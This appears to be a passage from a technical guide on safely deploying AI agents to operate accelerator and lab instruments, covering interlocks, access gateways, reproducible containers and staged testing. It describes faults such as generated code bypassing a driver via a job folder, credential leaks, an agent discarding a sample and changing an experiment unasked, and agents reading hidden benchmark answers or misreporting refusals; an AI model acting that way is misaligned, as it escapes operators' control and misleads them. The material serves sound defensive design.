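In the most direct published test, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University created six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy plate reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. The rotated plate result is especially encouraging because the robot's coordinates alone would not reveal the rotation. But six faults are a small sample, and each involved a visible problem with the equipment. The test did not include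 a plausible command for the wrong sample or a harmful retry. Genentech's retries also went through MHS, so the limits in MHS evidently allowed them.

A driver's limits also apply only to commands sent through it. At Carnegie Mellon, the robotic arm is controlled by a scheduler that watches a folder for job files, so generated code with write access to that folder could probably move the arm without going through the driver. Staff should close such routes and check the limits in the reference file against the instrument's manual, since a wrong answer in the set-up interview could become an enforced limit. As of 29 August 2026, noze found no public specification, conformance tests or written security model that outsiders could use to check the standard's guarantees.

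### Protections outside the agent's software

Du and colleagues say that a facility should not rely on the agent to enforce physical safety. They want the limits set in the firmware (the software built into a device) or the control library and, where neither has them, in the tools that the agent calls. A motor controller with a minimum gap in its firmware rejects any command for a smaller gap, whichever program sends it, as long as the agent's access doesn't also let it change the minimum.

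An equipment interlock checks the physical state instead of the command. If a position sensor reads 6 mm too high, a request for a 20 mm gap passes every software check but closes the magnets to a gap of 14 mm. A switch at the mechanical limit would still cut the motor's power if they went any further. Some protections need no electronics. *Safe-SDL* gives the example of rupture disks, which release the pressure in a vessel even if the whole control system fails. Such protections matter most for fast processes. One heating method in materials research exceeds 3,000 kelvin within milliseconds, long before an operator could press a button.

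An accelerator also has a machine protection system, which monitors conditions that can't be assessed from any single device. For example, it shuts off the electron beam if the beam strays too far from its path through an insertion device, because the intense X-rays may then hit and overheat the vacuum chamber. The shutdown protects the chamber but interrupts every other experiment. An agent should never be able to reset the system after a shutdown and try again, because a person has to find the cause first.

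Personnel safety systems keep people away from radiation, high voltage and moving machinery. At a beamline, they typically prevent the shutter from opening until someone has searched the enclosure and locked its door. Generated code may need to read whether the shutter is open, but it should have no way to change the safety system's logic or bypass a door switch.

Official guidance on industrial operational technology (the computers and networks that control physical equipment) supports this separation. The US standards institute NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) describes safety systems with their own sensors, logic and actuators, which bring a process to a safe state when it violates preset conditions. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, its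 Australian counterpart and other agencies, advises against using language models to make safety decisions. An agent may suggest a new interlock threshold, but under this advice it should not set one or decide whether a trip was justified.

Operators also need to be able to override the agent immediately, as Du and colleagues recommend. This takes two controls. One revokes the agent's write access, which blocks further commands but does not stop a motor that is already moving. The other stops the equipment and should work even if the network has failed. Operators need to know what each control leaves running, because an emergency stop on the wrong device could shut off the cooling along with the heater.

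### Ruined samples and misleading data

Interlocks don't stop an agent from ruining an experiment with commands that are safe for the equipment. After its fault test, the Carnegie Mellon system measured how a dye's signal changed with concentration. The highest concentrations saturated the plate reader, and the agent judged the curve too poor. It discarded the plate, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre, and repeated the measurement without asking anyone. The researchers had designed the workflow to allow this, and the second curve was good. If the plate had held an irreplaceable patient sample, discarding it could have been a disaster, even though every device would have stayed within its safe range.

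elmerdata.ai argues that permission to operate an instrument should be separate from permission to use up material or change the experiment. A facility can put this into practice by giving each run a budget of samples and a list of parameters that the agent may vary. Anything else needs a person's consent. That has a cost at night. In QuEra's trials, Claude often waited for confirmation of steps it judged slightly risky, and some experiments stood idle until morning.

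Equipment that is working correctly can still produce bad data. Tetsuwan Scientific measured 9,143 dispensed volumes to learn how precisely its robot pipettes. About a third of the variation came from liquid evaporating near the edges of the plates. The company had to randomise the order of dispensing and make other corrections before it could measure the pipetting itself. An agent that adjusted the pump to reduce this variation would have been correcting the wrong thing, perhaps for weeks, even though its commands were safe.

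An independent measurement is the best defence. QuEra checked its agent's laser settings with an instrument that the agent had not used for tuning. The check confirmed those settings. It also revealed that an experienced specialist's manual settings had a noise peak near 220 kHz that the usual instruments didn't show. For the gap sweep, a second beam-size monitor elsewhere on the ring would provide the same kind of check.

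### Coverage of the six faults

The entries in the table hold if each protection works as described in the preceding sections. "Stops" means the protection normally prevents the main damage, and "helps" means it does so only in some cases.

| Fault | Container | Service separation | Gateway | Value check | Approval | Interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Loop exhausts the memory | Stops: the kernel kills the script at its limit. | Helps: a separate machine spares the other services. | No: using memory sends no control request. | No: there is no setpoint to check. | Helps: a reader may spot the endless loop. | No: it watches equipment, not memory. |
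| 2. Script deletes outside files | Stops: the files are absent or read-only. | Helps: the script has no rights to other services' files. | No: deleting files doesn't use the control network. | No: a file path is not a setpoint. | Helps: a reader may notice the wrong path. | No: it doesn't protect files. |
| 3. Script sends out credentials | Stops: the script has no key and no outside route. | Stops: other services hold the keys. | No: internet traffic doesn't pass through it. | No: it doesn't inspect outgoing data. | Helps: a reader may see the address, unless a package hides it. | No: the equipment's state doesn't change. |
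| 4. Out-of-range value | No: the sweep needs its route to the setpoint. | No: the run has the right to write there. | No: it checks names, not values. | Stops: 2 mm is below the minimum, if the script can't bypass the check. | Helps: the summary shows the smallest gap. | Stops: a limit switch cuts the motor's power. |
| 5. In-range value to the wrong device | No: the command is ordinary network traffic. | Helps: rights for one run can exclude the neighbour. | Helps: it refuses the neighbour unless the approved request named it. | No: 20 mm is legal there too. | Helps: the operator may notice the device number. | No: the neighbour's gap is safe. |
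| 6. Correct sweep at the wrong time | No: the script behaves as intended. | No: every service uses its rights correctly. | Helps: an operator can withdraw permission. | No: every value is legal. | Helps: the operator may know the schedule. | No: the equipment stays in a safe state. |

Nothing in the table reliably stops faults 5 and 6. For fault 5, the script can begin with a very small move and ask the user whether the light at the intended beamline changed. The gap readback alone isn't enough, because if the agent chose the wrong device, that device's readback will still change as expected.

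For fault 6, the gateway needs to know about the other experiment. Each beamline could have a PV that its users set to 1 during a sensitive measurement, and the control system could combine these into a single value, here called `BEAM:HOLD`. The write rule for the sweep then needs two additions:

```
ASG(SWEEP) {
  INPA(AGENT:RUN:ID04)
  INPB(BEAM:HOLD)
  RULE(1, READ)
  RULE(1, WRITE, TRAPWRITE) { CALC("A=1 && B=0") }
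}
```

The gateway now blocks the sweep's writes while any group has its process variable (PV) set to request a steady beam. A group that forgets to set its PV gets no protection. If a group sets its PV during a sweep, the magnets stay at their last gap, so the sweep's stopping plan has to include a rule on whether an operator may move them back before that group's measurement begins.

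## Making environments and runs reproducible

Fault 5 can produce a convincing plot, so a physicist may not doubt a gap sweep until weeks after it ran. By then the software, the agent's model and the magnet settings may have changed. To find out which device the script moved, staff need a record of the run and a way to rerun its code without affecting the ring.

### Four meanings of "reproducible"

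*Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments* credits the ALS system with "fully reproducible artifacts". For the gap sweep, that could mean four different things.

| What someone repeats | Example | What a container contributes |
|---|---|---|
| The software environment | Start Python with the same version of every library | Nearly everything, if the image still exists |
| The calculation | Run the saved plotting program on the saved readings | The same libraries, but not the data, the random numbers or the date |
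| The agent's code | Send the same request and get the same script | Almost nothing, because a hosted model runs elsewhere |
| The measurement | Sweep the gap and measure the beam again | Nothing beyond the script's software, because the ring is not in the image |

According to the same paper, Podman ensures reproducibility across development workstations and control-room servers. That claim is reasonable for running one image on two machines, but it does not cover rebuilding the image a year later.

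### How often rebuilding and rerunning work

Docker and Podman build an image from a list of instructions called a Dockerfile. Many Dockerfiles fetch the newest version of a library at build time, so the same file can produce different images in March and April. A literature review in *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) found that some scientific papers still claim that sharing a Dockerfile guarantees the same environment as sharing the image.

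They then tested the claim by repeating 5,298 builds that had succeeded on GitHub in 2023. Less than two years later, 3,836 (72%) still succeeded. They could compare the packages in the new and original images in 1,096 cases. Only 70 of the new images had the same version of every package, and 573 had the same packages, ignoring versions.

Keeping the original image avoids this problem, but a facility has to store its own copy. Of the 3,620 images from the 2023 builds that had been uploaded to registries, which are servers that store images, 2,079 were no longer available. The sample came from public software projects, so a laboratory could lose a larger or smaller share of its images.

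Solarin (2026), in *It's Not Just Timestamps*, applied a stricter test by checking whether two consecutive builds from the same Dockerfile give images that match bit for bit. Of 2,000 GitHub repositories, 1,123 had a Dockerfile that built, and 30 of those passed. Fixing the timestamps raised the number that passed to 239. Many of the remaining differences were in logs and caches, which would not change a beam-size plot. Such differences matter more for security, because without an exact match nobody can confirm by rebuilding that a published image came from its published Dockerfile.

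Saved notebooks often fail too. In *Containing the Reproducibility Gap*, Samuel, Mietchen and colleagues (2026) reran 443 notebooks from 116 repositories cited in biomedical papers. Their software built a container for each repository and guessed any undeclared packages from the notebooks' import lines. Only 59 notebooks ran without an error, and 15 reproduced the output of every cell. Of the 384 that failed, 172 stopped at a missing module and 93 at a missing file. Of all 443 notebooks, 114 used something that can change between runs, such as random numbers or the current time.

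This was a hard test because the containers used Python 3.10, although some notebooks dated from Python 2.7, and an import line gives a package's name but not its version. A cell that prints today's date also counts as a mismatch. Still, the results show the risk to any laboratory of saving notebooks without the image they ran in. *Characterising Bugs in Jupyter Platform* (2025) summarises an older study of 1.4 million GitHub notebooks, in which 24% ran and about 4% gave the same results.

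Code from agents also varies because the agent chooses its packages afresh each time. In *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, Vangala and Malik (2026) gave Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist 50 programming tasks in each of four languages and ran the results in clean containers. At the first attempt, 86% of Claude Code's Python projects ran, compared with 88% of Codex's and 32% of Gemini's. All the Python projects ran after at most ten rounds of repair. In an earlier study of 300 projects, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025) found that 89% of the three agents' Python projects ran at the first attempt.

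Vangala and Malik also had Claude Code do every task two more times from scratch. The three attempts at a task never all declared the same packages. Averaged over the languages, Claude Code also used outside packages in 92% of the tasks that a language's standard library could handle. None of the tasks involved outside services, so the study isn't direct evidence about scripts that talk to an EPICS server. But the results are a good reason for a facility to choose the packages itself and tell the agent which ones are available.

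### Fixing the environment

The following procedure produces an image that staff can identify, keep and start again years later.

1. Staff list the packages that scripts may use, and a tool such as pip-tools turns the list into a lock file. The lock file names one exact version of every package, together with a hash, a fingerprint computed from the contents of the package's file.
2. Staff review the packages and copy the files to a package store inside the facility.
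3. They build the image from that store, with pip's `--require-hashes` option switched on. Pip then refuses any file whose fingerprint doesn't match the lock file.
4. They test the image, upload it to the facility's own registry and note the digest that the registry reports. The digest is a hash that identifies the image's exact contents and settings.
5. The execution service starts every run from that digest and refuses requests to install anything.

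The lock file has to include packages that are installed only because other packages need them. Vangala and Malik point out that installing pandas, a common data-analysis library, also installs numpy and four others. Solarin's example of a reproducible Dockerfile fixes the base image by digest and the web library Flask at version 3.0.0, but not the versions of the packages that Flask needs. Builds made a year apart would therefore probably differ, even though two made on the same day match.

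A digest differs from a tag, which is a label that anyone with the right access can move to another image. The container command shown earlier for analysis scripts ends with `localhost/beam-analysis`. Because that name has no tag, Podman assumes `latest`, and the next rebuild under the same name silently changes what the command runs. With an invented registry name and a shortened digest, the safer form is:

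```
images.lab.example/beam-analysis@sha256:9f2c...
```

Staff should copy the digest from the registry after the upload, because Podman may compress the image on the way and so change it.

Osprey's deployment guide leaves reproducibility mostly to the facility. Its example status table lists a database image as `mongo:latest`. The framework labels each container with the project's name, the project's folder and the deployment time, but not the image's digest. A `rebuild` command rebuilds the containers from scratch, which can bring in new package versions unless the Dockerfiles pin them. In development mode, the containers are supposed to use the developer's local copy of Osprey. If the deployment tool can't find that copy, it prints a warning and the containers install the public version from PyPI, so a developer who misses the warning tests that version instead of their own code.

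Fixing versions in a Dockerfile is less reliable than keeping the image. Malka and colleagues tested whether Dockerfiles rebuilt better when they followed common advice, including fixing versions. Following the advice explained only about 5% of the variation in whether a build succeeded and 12% of the variation in how many packages kept their exact version. Missing base images accounted for 43 of the 1,462 failed builds. The researchers suggest that projects where rebuilding is important consider Nix or Guix, package managers designed for repeatable builds, which can also produce container images.

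Some of the software used in a measurement is not in the image. The host supplies the kernel and its drivers, the motor controller has its own firmware, and the EPICS server runs on another machine. A firmware update that changes how a controller rounds positions could shift a gap slightly without changing any digest. The execution service should record the versions of all these components at the start of each run. Many test instruments report their model, serial number and firmware version in reply to the standard query `*IDN?`. For older equipment, someone has to keep a list by hand.

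### How a fixed image limits damage

If the execution service can't install packages, the agent can't use it to install a hostile one, whether the agent invented the package name or copied it from planted text. The analysis container's read-only file system and restricted network already block most installations. The lock file also protects the build, when the builder usually has a network connection. If an attacker replaces a file in the package store, its hash no longer matches the one in the lock file and the build stops.

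An agent that needs a package missing from the image must ask for it, and a review may take hours or days. During a fault on a running accelerator, the agent will have only what the image contains, so the package list should include the libraries that operators use for diagnosis. A matching hash shows only that a file is the one staff locked, so if they locked a hostile package, every later build will include it.

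Staff can also use the digest to return to an earlier image. If plots look wrong after Monday's update, they can start the next run from Friday's digest and see whether the problem disappears. However, returning to an old image brings back its security flaws, so it is reasonable to keep old images for reruns without a network connection and to use only current ones for live equipment.

Rolling back to an old image can also restore old safety limits. Osprey's deployment tool writes a complete configuration file into each service's build folder. If that file contains the write limits and a Dockerfile copies it into the image, a rollback to last year's image would restore that year's limits, such as the minimum gap, along with its libraries. The limits belong outside the image, in a service that always holds the current values.

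### What each run should record

According to *Agentic AI for Multi-Stage Physics Experiments*, the ALS system saves logs, results in JSON (a structured text format), figures and Jupyter notebooks for every run. The paper describes these as a complete provenance trail, meaning a history of where each result came from. The table compares these records with what an investigator would need.

| Item | What it lets an investigator establish | What the ALS and Osprey papers describe |
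|---|---|---|
| Request | What the user asked for | Conversation threads and saved states of the agent |
| Model and settings | Which model wrote the code, and from what input | Local and outside model providers; no mention of saving the exact version, settings or full input |
| Plan | How the agent understood the request | Saved, in a form that operators can inspect |
| Generated code | What ran | Saved as notebooks |
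| Image digest | Which libraries the code used | Not mentioned |
| Approvals | Who approved which text, and when | The system saves its state while it waits for approval; no mention of a lasting record of the person and the approved text |
| Commands with times | Which channels the script changed, and to what values | Logs, without a description of their contents |
| Instrument state before and after | What the script found and what it left behind | Not mentioned |
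| Raw data | Whether the plot follows from the readings | JSON results; no mention of whether they include every reading |

The system may save more than its papers mention. A facility can check by trying to fill in the table for one old run.

Some of the missing items are recorded elsewhere. The ALS archive records the history of many channels, so an investigator could look up a gap's position before the sweep. The archive does not normally show which program changed the gap, but the gateway's log of writes can, if the facility stores the run number with it. Matching the archive to the log requires synchronised clocks. The sweep waits five seconds after each move, so a clock that is six seconds off would assign a beam size to the wrong gap.

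The raw data for the sweep are the 300 beam-size readings per device, each with its own timestamp and the actual gap at that moment. Averaging five readings would hide whether they were all the same stored value from the gateway.

A notebook is a convenient but not fully reliable record, because people can edit it or run its cells in a different order and then save it under the same name. The execution service should also save the exact script it received, with a hash, where neither the agent nor the generated code can change it. The record should leave out keys and passwords, since many more people will read it than will run a sweep.

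### Why the same request may produce different code

Saving the script matters because the model may not produce the same one again. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how each one is chosen. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, and a program then draws one token, usually with a pseudo-random number generator. The chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice, so one different token near the start can lead to a different script.

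Two settings seem to make a model's output repeatable. A fixed seed makes the random number generator produce the same series of numbers, and a temperature of zero makes the program pick the most probable token every time. Some models don't offer these settings. For example, *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports that GPT-5 does not let users set the temperature.

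Even where the settings exist, the model's probabilities can change slightly between runs. Computers round the results of additions, so the order of the numbers matters. For example, in Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A hosted model processes several customers' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the processor adds numbers. That size varies with the load on the server, which users can't control. Willison (2025) quotes the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, which considers this varying load the main reason that hosted models give different outputs for the same input.

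The rounding differences are tiny and usually change nothing. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several kinds of processor and found a negligible effect on tokens with a probability near 0 or 1, but a significant effect on those between about 0.2 and 0.8. In a script, a closing bracket may have a probability near 1, while two ways of averaging the readings may be about equally likely.

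The provider may also replace the model without changing its name. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered a `system_fingerprint` value with each answer so that users could detect such changes. If a provider returns a value like this, the run record should include it, although users cannot restore the old model with it.

Agents add other causes of variation between runs, which according to Hydari and Iqbal include retrieved documents, memory, available tools, timeouts and live data. The gap-sweep request is for values from "the last three days", so the same request a month later refers to different data, even if the model gives identical output.

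A facility that runs its own model has more control. The ALS can use models on a computer inside the control-room network, and staff can keep the model's files as they keep an image. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software for running models that performs its additions in the same way whatever the batch size. This can make a single model call repeatable if the input, settings and hardware are also the same.

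A model's output can be worded differently from run to run and still produce the same result. In the GPT-5 study, three runs of the same task each had a success rate close to 96%, although the tests that the model wrote could differ. But for an investigation, a new script that probably does the same thing is much less useful than the script that moved the magnets.

### Rerunning the gap sweep a month later

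Suppose a physicist suspects that last month's sweep of device 4 moved device 5 instead. The record contains notebooks for the three programs, and Jupyter has a command that runs every cell of a notebook in order.

The program that finds the smallest and largest gaps only reads the archive, so running it again is safe. It should give the same answer if the script contains fixed dates, but if the script calculates "three days ago" from the current time, a later run will return different values. Some archives also thin out old data to save space, which is another reason to save the values with the run.

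The plotting program is also safe to rerun. The physicist can start a container from the recorded digest with no network connection and give it the saved readings. Comparing the plotted numbers is better than comparing the image files, because an image file can contain its creation time. If the program estimates error bars by random sampling, it also needs the original seed.

Rerunning the sweep program would move the magnets again if the program had access to them. Its 60 setpoints were reasonable a month ago, but the script doesn't show what has changed since then. Another group may now be measuring with light from device 4. Staff may have raised the minimum gap after an inspection or reassigned the channel name to different hardware during maintenance. The gap will also start from a different position, so the first step may be much larger than before.

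An approval tied only to the script's text would not stop the replay, because the text is identical and last month's signature would still be valid. An approval therefore needs to name a single run and expire when that run ends. Old notebooks should open in an environment with read-only access, so that someone who presses the wrong button gets an error message.

To check the sweep program without moving anything, the physicist can replay it against recorded data:

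1. Start the container from the recorded digest, with no network connection.
2. Replace the EPICS read and write functions with stand-ins that use the saved record.
3. When the script writes a value, compare the channel and the value with the next write in the record.
4. When it reads the beam size, return the next saved reading.
5. Stop at the first write that differs from the record.

The last step is necessary because the saved readings belong to one particular series of moves. If someone changes the script from 30 points to 40, the recording has no beam sizes for the new gaps. The stand-in can also skip the five-second waits, so an hour's measurement takes seconds to replay, but the replay won't reveal timing mistakes.

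A changed script can run against a simulated EPICS server, as in a trial run before approval, if the server also uses a model to calculate the beam size for each gap. The plot shows only what the model assumes about the beam, so a flat curve from a simulator is not evidence about whether the ring has hysteresis.

In this case, the physicist may be able to answer the question from the recorded writes before replaying the run. If the writes went to `ID05:GAP:SET`, the script moved the wrong device. If they went to `ID04:GAP:SET`, the physicist can check the archive to see which gap changed, in case someone had connected the channel to the wrong hardware.

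If the original measurement turns out to be useless, someone has to repeat it on the ring. The repeat is a new run and needs a fresh reading of the machine's state, up-to-date limits and a new approval. The two curves may differ even if both sweeps were correct, because the beam current, the temperature or the settings of other magnets have changed. To find out why they differ, the physicist can start with the state recorded before and after each run.

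## Testing the deployment before it controls live equipment

Before a new deployment runs its first sweep, a facility can connect it to the same imitation equipment that replays old sweeps. The deployment can make its mistakes there, and the facility can then give it access to the ring in steps.

### Five stages

Engineers introduce other automatic controllers in much the same way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to programs that learn control by trial and error, goes from simulator tests to a "shadow mode", in which the new program only logs what it would have done. A limited deployment follows, and full deployment has to wait until staff have tested rollback and monitoring. For the gap sweep, the stages could look like this:

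| Stage | What the deployment can reach | Condition for moving up | Event that sends it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mock control system | Invented values | The agent completes a list of typical requests, and the log contains every tool call. | None; staff fix the fault and repeat the stage. |
| 2. Simulator with faults | A simulated EPICS server behind a copy of the real gateway | Every boundary test passes, and 300 varied sweeps produce no write outside the approved request. | A tool fails for no known reason: back to stage 1. |
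| 3. Read-only access | Live values, through the read-only gateway | For a month, staff find no serious error in the scripts the agent proposes. | Any write reaches the equipment: back to stage 2. |
| 4. Supervised writes | Two or three low-risk channels, with an operator watching | The agent completes 30 runs without an unapproved write, and the operator stop works every time. | An unapproved write, or a gap in the logs: back to stage 3. |
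| 5. Wider use | More channels, one group at a time | Each new group starts at stage 4. | The same events as in stage 4, or damage to anyone's experiment: back to stage 3. |

These numbers are suggestions, and a facility with an irreplaceable instrument may want higher ones. It matters more that staff write them down before testing starts, when nobody is yet impatient to use the agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends turning requirements into measurable assertions. A tester can check "all 60 writes went to the requested device", but "the agent handles gap sweeps reliably" is too vague to check.

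A deployment goes back to an earlier stage if its logs have a gap, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of agents that run computer services, recommends returning to shadow mode when unsupported actions increase or the monitoring coverage changes. It also bases promotion on what a system has done with its present authority, not on its model's capability. Under that rule, a new model with better benchmark scores can't skip a stage.

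### Mock and simulated equipment

Osprey includes a mock control system for stage 1. According to Osprey's *Part 3*, a tutorial for the earlier LangGraph version, the mock accepts any channel name and assigns a value based on the words in it. A name that contains "pressure" gets a typical vacuum reading, and a name without a recognized word gets 100. An insertion device's gap would therefore start at about 100 mm, far outside the sweep's range of 14 to 43 mm. The mock can show whether the agent picks the right tools and calls them in a workable order, but it can't test refused channels because it accepts every name.

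*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents against stand-ins for every tool that changes something. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests exposed failed tool calls and a model server set up without the component that recognises tool calls. They do not test the real system's behaviour, delays, stored state or side effects.

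In Osprey, one field in the settings switches from the mock to EPICS. The tutorial suggests separate settings files for development and production, with an environment variable to select the production file. Staff can then test the same code they will later deploy, but one wrongly set variable would point a test at the ring. This is another reason to give the test machine no route to the control network.

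For stage 2, the facility needs equipment that responds. In *Expanding LUME to Support Virtual Accelerators and Digital Twins*, Roussel, Miskovich and colleagues (2026) describe software that puts an accelerator simulation behind ordinary EPICS channels. They call the result a virtual accelerator if it has no connection to the live machine, and a digital twin if it exchanges data with the machine. At SLAC's X-ray laser, automated tests run every night against a virtual accelerator to check the code through which Badger, an optimisation program, operates the real machine. The virtual accelerator can use the real PV names because it runs in its own container, where a test command can't reach the real channels.

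*Closing the Loop* (2026) instead adds the prefix `VM-` to every simulated name. That protects the machine even if someone leaves a network route open, but a gateway rule for `ID04:GAP:SET` would not match `VM-ID04:GAP:SET`, so the test could not use the real rules. The paper's virtual servers also don't link their PVs by default, so a sweep would change the gap setpoint without changing the beam size, and the plot would be flat whichever device the script moved. Because a flat plot is the expected result, a script with fault 5 would pass on this simulator.

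A better simulator for the gap sweep would calculate the beam size from the actual gaps of all the devices and give one of them deliberate hysteresis. A flat plot for that device would then mean that the script had failed. Building such a simulator need not be a large project. *Controlling a digital twin of the CEBAF injector from EPICS* (2026), which grew out of a summer student's project, describes a Matlab model of part of Jefferson Lab's accelerator that is connected to EPICS, so programs that normally communicate with the hardware can control the model instead.

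Testers can then add faults one at a time:

- The gap readback freezes at 20 mm while the magnets keep moving.
- The motor needs eight seconds for a move, so the script's five-second wait is too short.
- The position sensor reads 6 mm too high.
- Another beamline asks for a steady beam halfway through the sweep.

The tester should write down the correct response to each fault before the test. With the frozen readback, for example, the script should stop and report the mismatch, and a completed plot counts as a failure. Operators at SLAC rehearse abnormal conditions on virtual accelerators, and they could also use them to practise stopping an agent's sweep.

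### From reading to supervised writing

In stage 3, the agent reads live values and writes complete scripts, but nobody runs them on the ring. Staff make the measurement as usual, run the agent's script on the simulator from the same starting values, and compare the two lists of writes. At the ALS, Osprey's presets have separate gateway ports for reading and writing, so the deployment would get only the read port.

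Once the agent's commands differ from those of the physicist's script, shadow mode can't show how the agent would have reacted to the results of its own commands. If the script sets the gap to 30 mm and the agent would have set it to 25 mm, the live beam size results from the 30 mm gap.

Stage 4 covers that case on channels where the worst permitted value does little harm. During time reserved for machine studies, a facility could start with an insertion device whose beamline is closed for maintenance and limit the device's gap to 30–43 mm. The operator should watch the equipment on a separate screen, because the agent's plot may contain the mistake the operator is looking for.

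### Tests at each boundary

Each item in the next table tests a protection, and most use the example settings from earlier sections. Testers should run them all on the simulator first.

| Boundary | Test | Expected result | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource limits | One script fills the memory, and another keeps starting processes. | The kernel kills the first at 4 GB and stops the second from exceeding 256 processes. | Podman's record of the run; the host's own monitoring |
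| File access | A script tries to read a marked file on the host, changes its input data, and leaves a link named `plot.png`. | The read and the change fail, and the program that collects results rejects the link. | The run's output, for the marker; the input's hash on the host; the collecting program's log |
| Outside connections | A script contacts a test server and looks up a host name that nobody else uses. | Neither request leaves the facility. | The logs of the test server and of the name server for that host name |
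| Refused channels | A script writes to device 4, which is allowed, and then to device 5. | Only device 4 changes. | The gateway's log; the writes that the simulated EPICS server received |
| Out-of-range values | A script sends 2 mm through every EPICS library in the image. | The script gets an error, or the server uses 14 mm. | The setpoint and actual gap on the EPICS server |
| Lost connection | The tester unplugs the execution machine during move 30. | The writes stop, the lock expires after 30 seconds, and an operator gets an alert. | The server's list of writes; the lock service's log |
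| Two clients | During a sweep, another run asks for device 4, and an operator's screen tries to move it. | The lock service refuses or queues the run. The server refuses the operator's write until the operator withdraws the agent's permission. | The lock service's log; the EPICS server's log |
| Operator stop | While the gap is moving, the operator withdraws permission and presses the equipment stop. | No later write gets through, and the motor halts. | The time of the last write; the gap readback |

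A person should write these scripts and run them directly in the execution container. If the tester instead asks the agent to write to device 5, the agent may decline, so the request never reaches the gateway and its block isn't tested. When dos Reis and Dravid told their microscope agent to make the forbidden 95-degree tilt, the agent sent the call, but a more cautious model might have corrected the angle itself, which would have left the server's check untested.

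For the same reason, an agent's statement that "the system refused the write" is weak evidence. The agent may never have sent the write, or it may have misread a timeout. A refusal in the gateway's log is much better evidence because the gateway recorded it independently. But some logs contain only accepted writes, so a missing entry could also mean that the script crashed early. The test for refused channels therefore starts with a permitted write to device 4. The tester knows that the gateway blocked the request for device 5 if the log shows the write to device 4, a recording of the network traffic shows the script searching for device 5, and the simulated server received nothing for device 5.

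The lost-connection test needs a second version, in which the connection fails after the server has accepted a gap but before the script gets the reply. The software passes if it reads the gap before sending anything again. Du and colleagues also say that software should not report a cancellation as complete without confirmation, so the stop test has to measure when the motor halted, not when the screen showed "stopped".

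Approval needs its own test. BAIT MCP, the tool server for APS beamlines, deliberately has no approval step. Its commands for setting a device and running a plan take effect immediately, and Du and colleagues leave confirmation to whatever agent program connects to the server. A facility that connects a new agent program should therefore ask it to set a device on the simulator and check that nothing moves until a person approves.

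Before stage 4, staff should repeat the network and stop tests with the real gateway and servers. To test whether the gateway blocks writes to refused channels, they can give a real server a dummy PV that controls no equipment. If the gateway wrongly lets the write through, only the dummy PV's value changes.

### A benchmark on virtual instruments

Boundary tests don't show whether the agent can do the science. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability on 37 tasks from real condensed-matter experiments. Eighteen involve electrical transport, 17 involve scanning-probe images, and two involve calibration or choosing a model. In one task, the agent sweeps a current at several temperatures to find the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting.

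For nearly every task, the team turned recorded data into a virtual instrument. When the agent sets a voltage or a field, the instrument returns the value the real experiment measured at that setting, or an estimate based on neighbouring points. Ten combinations of model and coding program attempted each task five times, for a total of 1,850 runs. A language model graded each run from 0 to 4, and a second model gave the same grade in 79% of a sample of 207 runs.

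The average score was 1.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest at 2.22, just ahead of GPT-5.3-codex at 2.19, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest at 1.52. Newer models have since appeared, so the pattern of errors is more useful than the ranking. The agents met 70% to 83% of the criteria for taking the measurement but only 28% to 46% of those for analysing it. When nine of the ten combinations received clean data files and skipped the measurement, their analysis improved a lot, with Opus 4.6 rising from 46% to 79%. Cai and colleagues conclude that much of the difficulty comes from the long measurement session, and that agents can already help with measurements if people oversee the interpretation.

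Errors in operating the instruments made up only about 1.5% of what was missing from the answers. This figure isn't an accident rate, because the benchmark grades how good the measurement is and a virtual instrument can't break. The virtual instruments also don't simulate drift or hysteresis. The benchmark doesn't penalize wasted time, so an agent can take ten times as many readings as it needs without lowering its grade, but on the ring those readings would use up other people's beam time.

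Cai and colleagues also used two methods to keep the agents from reading the benchmark's answers. In some runs, a check inside Python identified which code was trying to read the hidden files, then allowed the virtual instrument's driver and blocked the agent's notebook code. In other runs, the answers were in a separate container with the instrument server, and the agent could reach that container only through the server's tools.

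Cai and colleagues consider the separate containers stronger than the Python check, which has to detect a forbidden read and, like Osprey's modified `caput` function, runs inside the process it is meant to restrict. With separate containers, the operating system's kernel enforces the boundary, and the agent's container has no path to the files. This advantage disappears if the agent's notebook code also runs in the container that holds the answers, so anyone who copies this arrangement should check where each piece of code runs.

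### Exact tests and sampled tests

Dos Reis and Dravid have 120 tests that run without a language model. These check things like argument limits, the simulator's output, and whether long jobs start and stop correctly. They give the same result every time and take about 18 seconds, so the software can run them after every change.

In some runs, three of the 15 tests that involve a model failed because the model put the steps of a longer task in the wrong order. Although dos Reis and Dravid call these failures reproducible, the same model passed all 15 tests in a separate comparison of five models. A single pass is therefore weak evidence that a model will pass the same test again.

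Most of the boundary tests in the table belong with the exact tests, since the system should refuse a fixed script the same way every time. One failure is enough to stop the deployment. Tests that send requests to the agent need to be repeated many times and measured by their failure rate.

### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake in a fraction *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent. The chance of *n* runs without a mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

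(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

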